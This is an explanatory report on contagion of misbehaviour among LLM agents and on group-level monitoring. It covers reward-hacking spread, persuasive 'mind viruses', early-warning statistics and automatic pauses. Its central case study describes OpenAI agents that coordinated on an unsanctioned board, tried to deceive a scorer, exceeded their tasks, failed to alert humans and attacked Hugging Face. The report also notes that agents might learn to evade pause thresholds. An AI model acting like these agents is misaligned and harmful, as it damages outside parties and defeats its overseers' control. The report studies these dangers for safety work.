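Contagion can't explain all of this cheating. The first cheaters made up 11 percent of the 191 agents, or 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbors, so most of the 21 had not seen another agent cheat. They may have been responding to honest neighbors' failures. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty.

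On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, although these networks also contained a planted cheater. Whether cheating spreads can therefore depend on the task. This result doesn't contradict the carry-over within conversations, because each agent in the networks worked on only one problem.

### The epidemic threshold

The *epidemic threshold* is the point where each infection leads to an average of one more. An outbreak tends to grow when the average is above one and dies out when it is below one, as in Watts's cascade condition.

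Suppose each cheater has three neighbors that have not yet seen a cheat, and each neighbor copies it with probability 0.44. Each cheater then leads to 3 × 0.44, or about 1.3, more cheaters on average. Starting from one cheater, the tenth round of copying alone adds about 16 more on average. With two such neighbors instead of three, each cheater leads to only about 0.9 more, and the chain dies out after an average of about eight cheaters, including the first.

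This calculation does not estimate the threshold in Vaid's networks, because the 44 percent covers agents with *at least one* cheating neighbor. Suppose these agents typically had two, and each neighbor independently led them to cheat with probability 0.25. About 44 percent would still cheat, but a cheater with three fresh neighbors would lead only 0.75 of them to cheat on average. Some of the 44 percent would have cheated anyway, and neighbors often stop being fresh because another cheater reaches them first. To estimate the threshold, researchers would have to count the additional cheating that each new cheater causes.

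The spread also depends on how long an affected agent keeps passing on its work. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) write the average number of new cases per affected agent as *dq*, where *d* is the number of agents to which it passes its work before it recovers or someone isolates it, and *q* is the probability that each recipient adopts the behavior.

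Wu and colleagues tested how agents responded to another agent's unfinished work in 20 scenarios. When the earlier agent had been about to take a prohibited action, four models carried out such an action in 40 to 95 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 5 percent on normal tasks. If these rates equaled *q*, the threshold would be about 1 to 2.5 handoffs. But they didn't measure *d* or whether the recipients would pass the behavior on, so they warn against inferring the threshold from these rates.

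Designers may also misjudge *d*. In one public testing setup, Wu and colleagues passed information between two supposedly separate environments over a shared network. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately found a way to communicate, as the next section describes.

### Testing a threshold in chains of agents

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) measured single agents' responses and tested whether those responses predicted the growth of cheating. They first trained small models that learned to cheat. A new agent then read *k* submissions that had passed the tests, all from one of these models, and wrote code for a different problem. Its passing submissions served as examples for the next agent, and so on for six steps.

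Suppose a small fraction *x* of the passing submissions are cheats. An agent that reads *k* of them sees one cheat with probability of about *kx*, and then cheats successfully with probability *θ*. An agent that sees no cheats submits other passing code with probability *u*. The fraction of cheats among the next agent's passing submissions is therefore about *Rx*, where

*R* = *kθ*/*u*.

The threshold for *R* is again 1. For example, if *k* = 5, *θ* = 0.2 and *u* = 0.5, *R* is 2 and the fraction doubles at each step. On easier problems *u* is higher, so there is more honest code and cheats make up a smaller share of the total.

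Hu and colleagues estimated *R* at 3.4 (95 percent interval 1.4 to 6.3) for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when the cheats included comments justifying them, and below 1 when they did not. Cheating increased along the chains as these comments became common. The model stayed the same, but agents changed the material that later agents read, so measuring *R* with the original cheats would not have revealed the growth.

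Hu and colleagues then added honest solutions to the pool of candidate submissions. They calculated from single-agent responses that cheating would stop growing when these additions made up about 53 percent of the pool. In the experiment, cheating grew with no additions, persisted at 36 percent, and declined at 53 and 69 percent. This is good evidence for a threshold near the predicted value, although they ran only three chains at each level and measured the single-agent responses using cheats from earlier chains.

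By the same formula, with *R* = 3.4, rare cheats decline if the reviewer accepts them less than 29 percent as often as other passing code. This calculation assumes that later agents never see the rejected cheats, but Vaid's reviewer left them in the record.

Which models copy cheats also depends on the experiment. With five examples from one of the trained cheaters, Hu and colleagues found cheating rates of 74 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, 16 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 0.2 percent for GPT-5.5. In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models copied cheats and Claude Opus 5.5 did not. GPT-5.5 cheated more when it could revise failed code. With ten examples, it cheated in 25 percent of the cases where its first attempt had failed.

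### Beliefs and hostile behavior

Agents can pass on beliefs as well as ways to cheat. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) developed messages that persuade an agent to adopt a belief and pass it on. If each contact succeeds with probability *p*, an agent needs more than 1/*p* contacts for the message to spread widely. The researchers measured success over up to ten successive agents and found that some messages kept spreading after losing their original content, so the spread of a message is a poor measure of how many agents still hold the original belief.

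Harmful messages generally spread less well than benign ones, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection. But when agents in three-player games drifted toward antisocial behavior, repeating their original instructions often made the drift worse, according to *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026).

### Strong contagion or an abrupt transition?

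Vaid's results show strong contagion but do not establish an abrupt transition. The natural order parameter, the share of agents that cheat, rose from 11 to 30 percent over time, but this does not show how its final value depends on a control parameter. Comparing networks with and without warnings gives only two points, which could lie on a smooth curve or on either side of a jump.

The first accepted cheat had most of the effect, which suggests a continuous transition. For GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent, and three raised it only to 94 percent. An abrupt transition is more likely if several cheats are much more persuasive than one, because a large group of cheaters can then sustain cheating even where a single cheater could not start an outbreak. Hu and colleagues note that cheating can still grow when *R* is below 1 if a large enough fraction of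 agents already cheat. However, the agents in Vaid's networks saw unlabeled code and may have responded differently to additional cheats.

An experimenter could test whether the transition is continuous or abrupt by varying the number of neighbors or warnings in small steps. At each step, some networks would start with few cheaters and others with many, and all would run until the share of cheaters stopped changing. If both kinds of network ended with the same share at every step, and that share changed smoothly between steps, the transition would probably be continuous. If they settled at different shares over some range, the group would have two stable states and could jump between them. Repeating the test in larger networks would show whether the difference persists or is a finite-size effect.

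In simulations by Banerjee and Moghaddas, removing an established claim was harder than preventing its spread. Cheating may also be harder to remove than to prevent if a shared record keeps accepted cheats, since Vaid's warnings worked poorly once the system had accepted one.

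## The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents began to coordinate

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to test separately began to work together. Without being told to by any human, about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a security test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string called a *flag*. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents reached Hugging Face by exploiting software flaws and using login details left exposed online.

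### What the investigators could see

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and could not query the research model. There was too much text for them to read, so they had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught several mistakes in the analysis and expect that others remain.

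The investigation dealt almost entirely with July 7 to 13. It did not examine how the behavior arose in training or how OpenAI responded. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, and the published report gives the number of agents launched only as "tens of thousands". OpenAI's own technical report also covers the earlier months, but Wijk and colleagues did not check that account. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly.

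### From a note in May to a board in July

According to OpenAI, the first note dates from May 12, when an agent in a training run needed a missing file and asked for it on a server from which agents installed software. Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own. By late June, agents taking ExploitGym were using the notes to share technical information. On July 4 their traffic overloaded the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and restarted the tests on July 7.

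Agents had a new board by the afternoon of July 8. That evening another agent, stuck on a task it had found impossible, asked for help in a different place without knowing about the first board, and its board became the main one. Because agents started these boards independently, the return of the messages was probably not due to chance. OpenAI was running thousands of agents that had the same training and faced similar obstacles, and a board could start once any one of them left a message where others would look.

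### Reconciling the counts

Different accounts of the incident give different numbers of participants, mostly because they count different groups:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched |
| About 1,200 | Agents that used the main board from July 8 to 13 |
| About 700 | Agents that attacked Hugging Face or did work clearly meant to help the attack |
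| 533 | Agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began |

Wijk and colleagues describe a group of 533 agents, over 90 percent of which joined the attack. At least 480 of the attackers therefore came from this group, and roughly 200 more were agents that had spent less time on the board. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) instead gives 533 as the number of attackers.

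The 700 attackers were 58 percent of the 1,200 agents that used the board. This share is lower than 90 percent probably because many of the agents had stopped running before the attack began or found the board after the attack had faded.

Nobody knows how many agents declined. Leech and Fraser put the number at around 50, or 10 percent, which matches the share of the 533 agents that did not join. Some of those agents may have been busy with something else. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused outright and another that limited what it did, but they did not count refusals in any of their systematic searches. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes two agents that walked away, but does not report how many others did. No agent alerted a human, and only three to six considered it.

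### Threshold, contagion or more agents?

The board grew quickly at first and then more slowly. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. If each participant had recruited others at a constant rate, growth from 1 agent to 53 in three hours would have led to about 2,800 agents after six. The slowdown suggests that agents mostly found the board on their own while searching the server for a way around their tasks, and that those searching at the time soon found it.

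Many more agents joined after OpenAI launched new batches on July 10 and 11, so the rise to 1,200 largely reflects more agents being run. To find out whether each running agent also became more likely to find the board, researchers would need the share that found it each hour, but OpenAI has not published how many were running.

The attack grew mainly because agents already on the board joined it, rather than through new launches. On July 11, the share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. The rise began after one agent became the first to extract private data from Hugging Face and another posted working instructions. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects. About 100 joined in the busiest hour, so the 700 attackers must have joined over at least seven hours.

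This share is a natural order parameter but, as in Vaid's networks, its rise over time does not show that the group passed a tipping point. The share could rise steeply because each agent joined as soon as it read that the attack worked, or because each waited until enough others had joined. Only in the second case would the group have a tipping point. The timing favors the first, since the steep rise followed a discovery. However, the instructions improved while the number of participants grew, so the curve alone can't separate their effects.

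The transcripts might separate them, because they record what each agent had read before it joined. A researcher could compare agents that had read the same instructions but seen different numbers of participants. Nobody has published such a response function.

The data also can't show whether the group would have stayed committed to the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many agents stopped running at once, including all eleven main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

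### Coordinators, vetoes and mailboxes

The board had no official leader, but one agent became an important coordinator. It had the same task as the board's founder and a larger budget, and the founder passed on its notes. On July 9 this agent sent about 20 percent of all the assignments on the board. By July 11 its share had fallen to about 5 percent, as other coordinators took charge of the attack. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with this agent, often through other agents.

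Agents also developed rules to avoid interfering with one another. They announced who owned a piece of work, and they posted HOLD or VETO to stop an action. One agent asked for consent to email a dataset's owner and dropped the idea when another vetoed it as manipulative. The rules often failed. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, received no reply and went ahead.

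Some conventions spread only after more than one attempt. On July 9 an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent created one, apparently independently, and its partners began to use it. Eight hours after that, another agent saw a new mailbox and copied the pattern within minutes. As in the naming game, agents reached a shared convention without anyone imposing it, although here they could read what the whole group was doing.

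### Four explanations

One explanation is that each agent was already inclined to exceed its task. In a training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. On May 13, an agent in training used someone's exposed login details to look for a file on Hugging Face. This inclination depends strongly on the prompt and the software around the model. In OpenAI's preliminary tests after the incident, agents with the prompt and software it uses for customers were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. But a fixed inclination can't explain why the share of agents attacking Hugging Face changed so much in one day.

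Unsolvable tasks help explain which agents used the board. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also used the board more often. These two causes are hard to separate because an agent with an impossible task has a reason to keep working until its budget runs out.

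But having an unsolved task was not enough to make an agent use the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, more than 4,000 had an unsolved task, so most of those never used the board.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task. They kept working because, after reading the ExploitGym paper, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to find out how to deceive it. The agents in the AI Village had made a similar mistake when they searched for a contact list that did not exist.

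The two reports differ on how this mistake led to the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent analyze the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified about 60 percent as mainly wanting to understand the scorer and about 30 percent as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

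Training for cooperation could explain why agents answered requests from unfamiliar agents. OpenAI trains its models to divide work through an official collaboration tool, and believes that some learned to cooperate without it. In rare cases during training, agents found notes that others had left on shared systems and began to reply, and training reinforced this behavior. The research model had also trained while the first board existed. This timing is consistent with the explanation, but OpenAI reports no comparison with an otherwise identical model that lacked this training.

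The fourth explanation is the interaction between the agents, since messages clearly changed what some of them did. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Other agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, sometimes under pressure from their peers. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

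Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much the interaction added, because they studied only agents that had used the board and had no comparison group of agents with the same tasks and budgets that never found it. The AI analysis found that, of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, only 21 gave helping others as a reason and 25 mentioned an assignment. But an agent that joined for its own benefit usually learned of the opportunity from the board. A controlled experiment, like Vaid's on cheating, would have to run the same agents with and without the messages.

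### What tests of single agents could have shown

A test that gave one agent an impossible task and a large budget could have revealed its readiness to break the rules. OpenAI created an evaluation of this kind after the incident. But such a test would not have shown how the agent responds to messages from other agents.

A tester could have measured that response by writing a board by hand, showing it to one agent at a time, and recording how often the agent replied, accepted an assignment or joined an attack on a simulated company. Varying the number of apparent participants would give a response function, which researchers could use to estimate whether joining would spread. The test would need long runs, because participation rose with reasoning effort. It could cover only a small sample of the possible boards, because real agents read long, constantly changing discussions.

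Rare behavior is harder to find. Suppose one agent in 5,000 would start a board on its own. A test of 100 agents would miss this 98 percent of the time, but a run of 20,000 would contain about four such agents. Testers can avoid this problem by assuming that an agent will start a board and measuring what happens next. They still could not have predicted when an agent would find a way into Hugging Face, the event that redirected the group.

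### What was changing before the attack

Several group-level quantities changed before July 11, but OpenAI measured most of them only afterward:

| Quantity | Change before the attack | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Serious unauthorized communication in training | Rose sharply during one run | Nobody; OpenAI measured it later from logs |
| Messages on the first board | Began on May 12 | An internal team saw an agent using the board in late May |
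| Suspicious network activity | Triggered an alert on June 27 | Staff traced it to agents using the board and let the test continue |
| Traffic on the shared server | Caused an outage on July 4 | Staff opened a security investigation on July 5 |
| Agents posting on the main board | Reached 76 in six hours | Nobody; OpenAI copied the stored messages on July 20 |
| Share of messages about deceiving the scorer | Was a majority by July 10 | Nobody; the investigators calculated it in August |

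During the training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common. Someone who tracked only the overall rate would have missed the increase.

OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because agents wrote openly about the board and their plans. But the estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of such behavior.

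An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. The responders on June 27 knew that agents were using an improvised board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the board's importance. On July 19, after an alert about later activity in its own systems, OpenAI began the investigation that uncovered the attack. Hugging Face had locked the agents out six days earlier.

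## Watching group-level quantities for an approaching transition

Developers could track the order parameters of a large group of agents while it runs, instead of calculating them after an incident, and intervene when one starts to change. Whether this gives enough warning depends on which quantity they track and the kind of transition.

### Choosing what to measure

A quantity is useful to watch if staff can estimate it from a sample, it changes before any harm occurs, and it has a known connection to the harm. Few quantities do well on all three.

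Agreement is easy to estimate, since polling 400 randomly chosen agents gives the majority margin with a standard error of at most 0.05, however large the group. But agreement has many causes. De Nobili's agents agreed because they were copies of the same model and shared its bias, and for one of the models tested, this bias even produced a peak in susceptibility.

The share of agents that show a behavior, such as cheating, is more clearly connected to harm. But a sample can easily miss a rare behavior. If 1 percent of agents cheat, staff need to sample about 300 to be 95 percent sure of including at least one cheater. Tracking cheating also can't prevent the first cases, so staff could instead track something that precedes it, such as how many agents can open a record that contains an accepted cheat.

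The largest connected group is the largest set of agents that can reach one another through their contacts. Its size limits how far anything can spread, and it can grow before anything harmful spreads. In a large random network, the group contains a negligible share of the agents when they average fewer than one contact each, 58 percent when they average 1.5, and 80 percent when they average two.

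A sample of agents can't reveal whether most of the agents are connected to one another. If agents have five contacts on average, over 99 percent of them belong to one connected group. But in a random tenth of these agents, each has on average only half a contact within the sample, so the sample splits into small, separate groups. Staff therefore have to log every contact, including those through channels that nobody planned.

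Message volume is the easiest quantity to measure, but it rises whenever a company launches more agents, so staff should at least divide it by the number running. High volume can also be the problem itself. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents competed for places in a job queue and wrote programs that contacted it 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

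The share of proposed code changes that agents merge into a shared program can't by itself distinguish teamwork from isolation, so the mechanism behind it matters. In another of its experiments, Anthropic recorded this share while groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. For two older models, the share fell steeply as the groups grew. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 merged most changes while also working on shared files.

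How similarly the agents act may be a better warning sign, and developers can measure it before the agents interact. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic warns that a system is more prone to sudden collapse if all its agents make the same bet. Granovetter's crowds suggest why. If everyone has the same threshold, nobody joins until it is reached, and then everyone does.

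### A coordination test that ignores the messages

Agents can coordinate without exchanging messages. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025; ICLR 2026) presents tests for coordination that need only a record of each agent's actions.

The agents played a guessing game in which each proposed a whole number and the sum had to match a hidden target. After each round they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. They did not know the others' guesses or the size of the group. If ten agents all respond to "too low" by adding one, the sum rises by ten and may overshoot the target, so the agents do better if they respond in different ways.

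The tests use *mutual information*, *I*(*X*; *Y*), which is how many bits knowing *X* reveals about *Y*. Suppose two agents each flip a coin, and the group succeeds if the coins match. Either coin alone reveals nothing about success, but the two together reveal it completely, which is one bit. Information that agents provide only jointly is called *synergy*. One of Riedl's tests looks for it by calculating

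*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁),

where *V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t* (the sum minus the target) and *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess, measured from an equal share of the target. *S* is positive if the group's error predicts the next error better than the separate guesses do when their contributions are added up. The formula subtracts overlapping information several times, so it can miss synergy when agents act alike.

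Riedl ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, 200 with each of three prompts, and compared the results with shuffled versions of the same data. The groups together showed highly significant synergy, but only about 3.5 percent of individual groups were significant at the usual 5 percent level, which is no more than chance would produce. An operator can therefore use the test to compare kinds of groups, but not to detect that a particular group has begun to coordinate.

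A second test measured how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. The result was close to zero when agents had only the basic instructions and when they also had personas, but clearly positive when agents with personas were told to think about what the others might do. The three prompts did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target. Synergy alone did not predict success, and it helped only in groups whose agents also provided overlapping information.

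A positive result also doesn't prove that agents have a secret channel, because the agents in this study influenced one another only through shared feedback. Riedl tested only one task, in which every action is a number and all agents act at the same time. Most deployed agents produce far less orderly records.

### How a group slows down near a threshold

Some warning signs can be detected without knowing what the agents are doing. Near many thresholds, a group takes longer to recover from small disturbances, which is called *critical slowing down*.

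The three-poll model shows how this works. Above its threshold of *e* = 1/3, each round shrinks a small majority margin by the factor

*a* = 1.5(1 − *e*).

At *e* = 0.5, *a* is 0.75, so a disturbance shrinks to 37 percent of its original size in about 3.5 rounds. At *e* = 0.35, *a* is 0.975 and the same recovery takes 40 rounds. At the threshold, *a* is 1 and a small disturbance hardly shrinks.

Nobody has to disturb the group to notice this, because chance does so in every round. With *N* agents, the random choices near a tie add about 1/*N* to the variance of the margin each round, while the variance left over from the previous round shrinks by a factor of *a*². In the long run the two balance, so that

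variance = *a*² × variance + 1/*N*, or variance = 1/[*N*(1 − *a*²)].

As *a* approaches 1, old disturbances last longer and pile up, and the variance grows. The *autocorrelation*, which measures how closely the margin in one round resembles the margin in the round before, equals *a* and rises too. For 10,000 agents, the formulas give:

| Noise *e* | Autocorrelation | Recovery time | Typical size of the margin |
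|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.5 rounds | 0.015 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 9.5 rounds | 0.023 |
| 0.35 | 0.975 | 40 rounds | 0.045 |

Recovery also slows before an abrupt transition. In the version with a biased coin and *e* = 0.2, a majority for B recovers in about two rounds when the coin is fair. Recovery takes about five rounds at a bias of 0.2 and 13 at a bias of 0.26, just before the majority collapses at 0.27. Slower recovery therefore suggests that a threshold is near, but it doesn't indicate whether the group will jump there.

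Measuring these signs from a sample is difficult. Suppose staff poll a new random sample of 100 of the 10,000 agents each round. The sampling error, about 0.1, is larger than the fluctuations they want to see, and it varies randomly from round to round. The measured autocorrelation would be about 0.02 at *e* = 0.5 and 0.17 at *e* = 0.35, instead of 0.75 and 0.975. After 100 rounds, each estimate would have a standard error of about 0.1, so staff could not reliably tell the two values of *e* apart.

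### Evidence from climate and lakes

A 2009 review by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, made critical slowing down well known. Experiments with lasers and nerve cells had already confirmed the effect under controlled conditions. The review also describes an analysis in which autocorrelation rose before each of eight abrupt changes in the Earth's past climate, including the shift about 34 million years ago that covered Antarctica with ice.

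A later experiment provides better evidence because the researchers caused the transition themselves. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), they gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilize its food web and monitored a neighboring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web finished changing.

Results from ordinary monitoring are less encouraging. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) concluded that early-warning signals have limited applicability to real lake data. A 2026 study of honey bees, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, reached a similar conclusion about predicting colony collapse.

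*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* (2016) found no critical slowing down before financial market crashes. Prices became more variable before every known crash, but seven similar rises in variability were not followed by a crash.

### Missed transitions and false alarms

A warning can appear only if the group approaches its threshold gradually. A metastable majority in the polling model recovers from small disturbances as quickly as ever until a rare series of coin flips overturns it, so its earlier data look like any other group's. In 2010 the climate researchers Ditlevsen and Johnsen considered whether chance had caused some of the abrupt climate changes in the historical record.

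Chance transitions can also make warning signs look more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so that none was approaching a threshold, and then selected 266 that had died out by chance. Before the collapse, variance and autocorrelation rose more often in these populations than in the simulations as a whole. A population that dies out by chance must first move far from its usual size, and this change looks like a warning. Someone who studied only past collapses would wrongly count it as a successful prediction.

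This doubt applies to the eight climate changes, which researchers chose because they had happened. Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeated experiments, in which researchers also see the cases that don't collapse. Repeating an experiment is much easier with AI agents than with climates, since a developer can run the same group hundreds of times.

This kind of monitoring can also miss fast changes. If recovery takes 40 rounds, staff need several hundred rounds to measure it well. A group whose noise falls from 0.5 to 0.3 within 20 rounds will cross the threshold long before staff can detect the change in the statistics. Similarly, the discovery that set off the steep rise in the July 2026 attack changed the agents' situation at once instead of moving them gradually toward a threshold.

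Staff may also be watching the wrong quantity. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, showed that the usual signs can be absent even in simple ecological models. When a system with several properties nears a transition, only a particular combination of them recovers more slowly from disturbances. If agents' tolerance for cheating nears a threshold but doesn't affect the length of their messages, message length will give no warning. Boerlijst and colleagues add that people often learn which combination matters only after the collapse.

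False alarms are also possible. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of systems that always show warning signs but never have an abrupt transition. A recent review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026), therefore recommends treating the signs as a reason to investigate further, not as predictions.

### Measuring the distance to collapse

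With enough repeated runs, researchers can estimate how close a group is to its tipping point without relying on the group's slowing down. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents that worked in three factories. Agents had to consume resources every day and dropped out if they ran short. They could send messages, give resources away or attack one another.

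Zhang and colleagues recorded how the population changed each day and calculated the average change at each population size. The average was zero at two sizes. The larger was a stable fixed point, and the smaller was a tipping point below which the community tended to die out. The two sizes were 19 agents apart in the ordinary community but only 5.4 apart when prompts steered the agents away from benevolence, so losing about five agents could then lead the community to die out.

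This distance is easier to interpret than a rise in variance, but estimating it requires runs in which the community collapses. The figures also depend on the model, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so developers would have to repeat the measurement after every update.

When prompts made agents value power more, the largest group of agents that could all reach one another by following messages from sender to recipient shrank from about 95 to 80 percent of the community. Losing contact was a bad sign here, but in the July incident the danger came from agents gaining contact, so an alarm has to be set for the direction of change that matters in the particular system.

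### What developers monitor

Most monitoring tools still analyzed each agent separately, according to *LumiMAS* (2025). The paper's system logs the activity and communication of all agents together, flags abnormal behavior, and uses language models to look for the cause.

Normal behavior is hard to define for agents that change as they interact. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) adapts a factory tool that sounds an alarm when a measurement leaves its usual range. The paper argues that a fixed range is useless for such agents, so it lets the range follow their natural drift. However, the range could also follow a harmful change that happens slowly enough.

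Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe the safeguards Anthropic used when 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in a closed environment without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions afterward. Checks on single actions can stop a forbidden command however the group behaves, but they may miss a change made up of many permitted actions, such as agents gradually adopting a wrong assumption from their shared database.

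### Small deliberate disturbances

Staff can disturb the group slightly and time its recovery, instead of waiting for chance fluctuations. Scheffer and colleagues note that such a disturbance can be small enough not to push the system over its threshold. In some models, disturbing one small area is enough to reveal that the whole system is at risk.

In a polling group of 10,000 that is near a tie, switching 1,000 agents from B to A raises the margin by 0.2. Ten rounds later, the remaining increase is about 0.01 at *e* = 0.5, 0.07 at *e* = 0.4 and 0.14 at *e* = 0.35. These differences are large compared with the chance fluctuations, so one short test can show them, while passive observation might take hundreds of rounds to provide the same information.

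A developer could introduce a harmless convention among language-model agents, such as an unusual way of naming files, and measure how far it spreads and how long it lasts. The result would apply to harmful behavior only if harmful behavior spreads in a similar way. Vaid's and Hu's experiments on cheating give reason to doubt this, because copying in them depended on details such as labels and comments. The planted convention could also remain in the agents' notes and interfere with their work.

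Quick recovery from a small disturbance doesn't show that a group can withstand a large one. With *e* = 0.2 and a bias of 0.2, the majority for B recovers from small disturbances in about five rounds, but switching about 18 percent of the agents to A at once would push the group past its tipping point. A tester has to try larger disturbances to find this danger, preferably on a copy of the group that can't do any harm.

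### Growing the group in stages

Developers can also increase the number of agents gradually and check the group at each size. This would reveal problems that grow steadily, such as the falling share of merged code in Anthropic's experiments. It can also expose limits in the agents' environment. When Martin and colleagues put 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. They gave each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine instead.

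Doubling the group at each stage keeps the additional computing moderate. Going from 10 to 1,280 agents takes eight stages, and the first seven use 1,270 agents in total. If all stages last equally long, running them all takes about twice as much computing as running the full group once. The delay may matter more to a company, because eight stages take eight times as long as one. Stages near a threshold should be longer, since the group takes longer to settle there.

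A group that works at one size may fail at the next, as the flocking simulations showed. Growing the group in stages still limits the damage, because a failure that first appears at 640 agents involves 640 agents instead of many thousands.

### Automatic pauses

A warning is useful only if someone acts on it in time. Because agents work faster than people can review what they do, a developer might have software pause the whole group when a monitored quantity passes a set limit.

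The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 groups are approaching a harmful transition. An alarm that detects nine of them but also goes off in 5 percent of the other groups will sound about 58 times, and about 49 of those will be false. Pausing the group every time is worthwhile only if each transition prevented would have done at least 6.5 times as much harm as a pause. That is probably true for a group that could attack another company, but it may not be for one that might write inconsistent code.

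Agents that know the limit might also learn to stay below it. Scheffer and colleagues describe something similar in financial markets, where traders exploit any predictable pattern until it disappears. Keeping the limit secret would help, but agents that lose work to pauses during training could still learn to avoid whatever triggers the pauses.

Pausing the agents doesn't remove what brought the group close to its threshold, because they will resume with the same messages, files and unsolved tasks. Erasing the shared record may not be enough either, since OpenAI's agents soon started a new message board after losing their first one.
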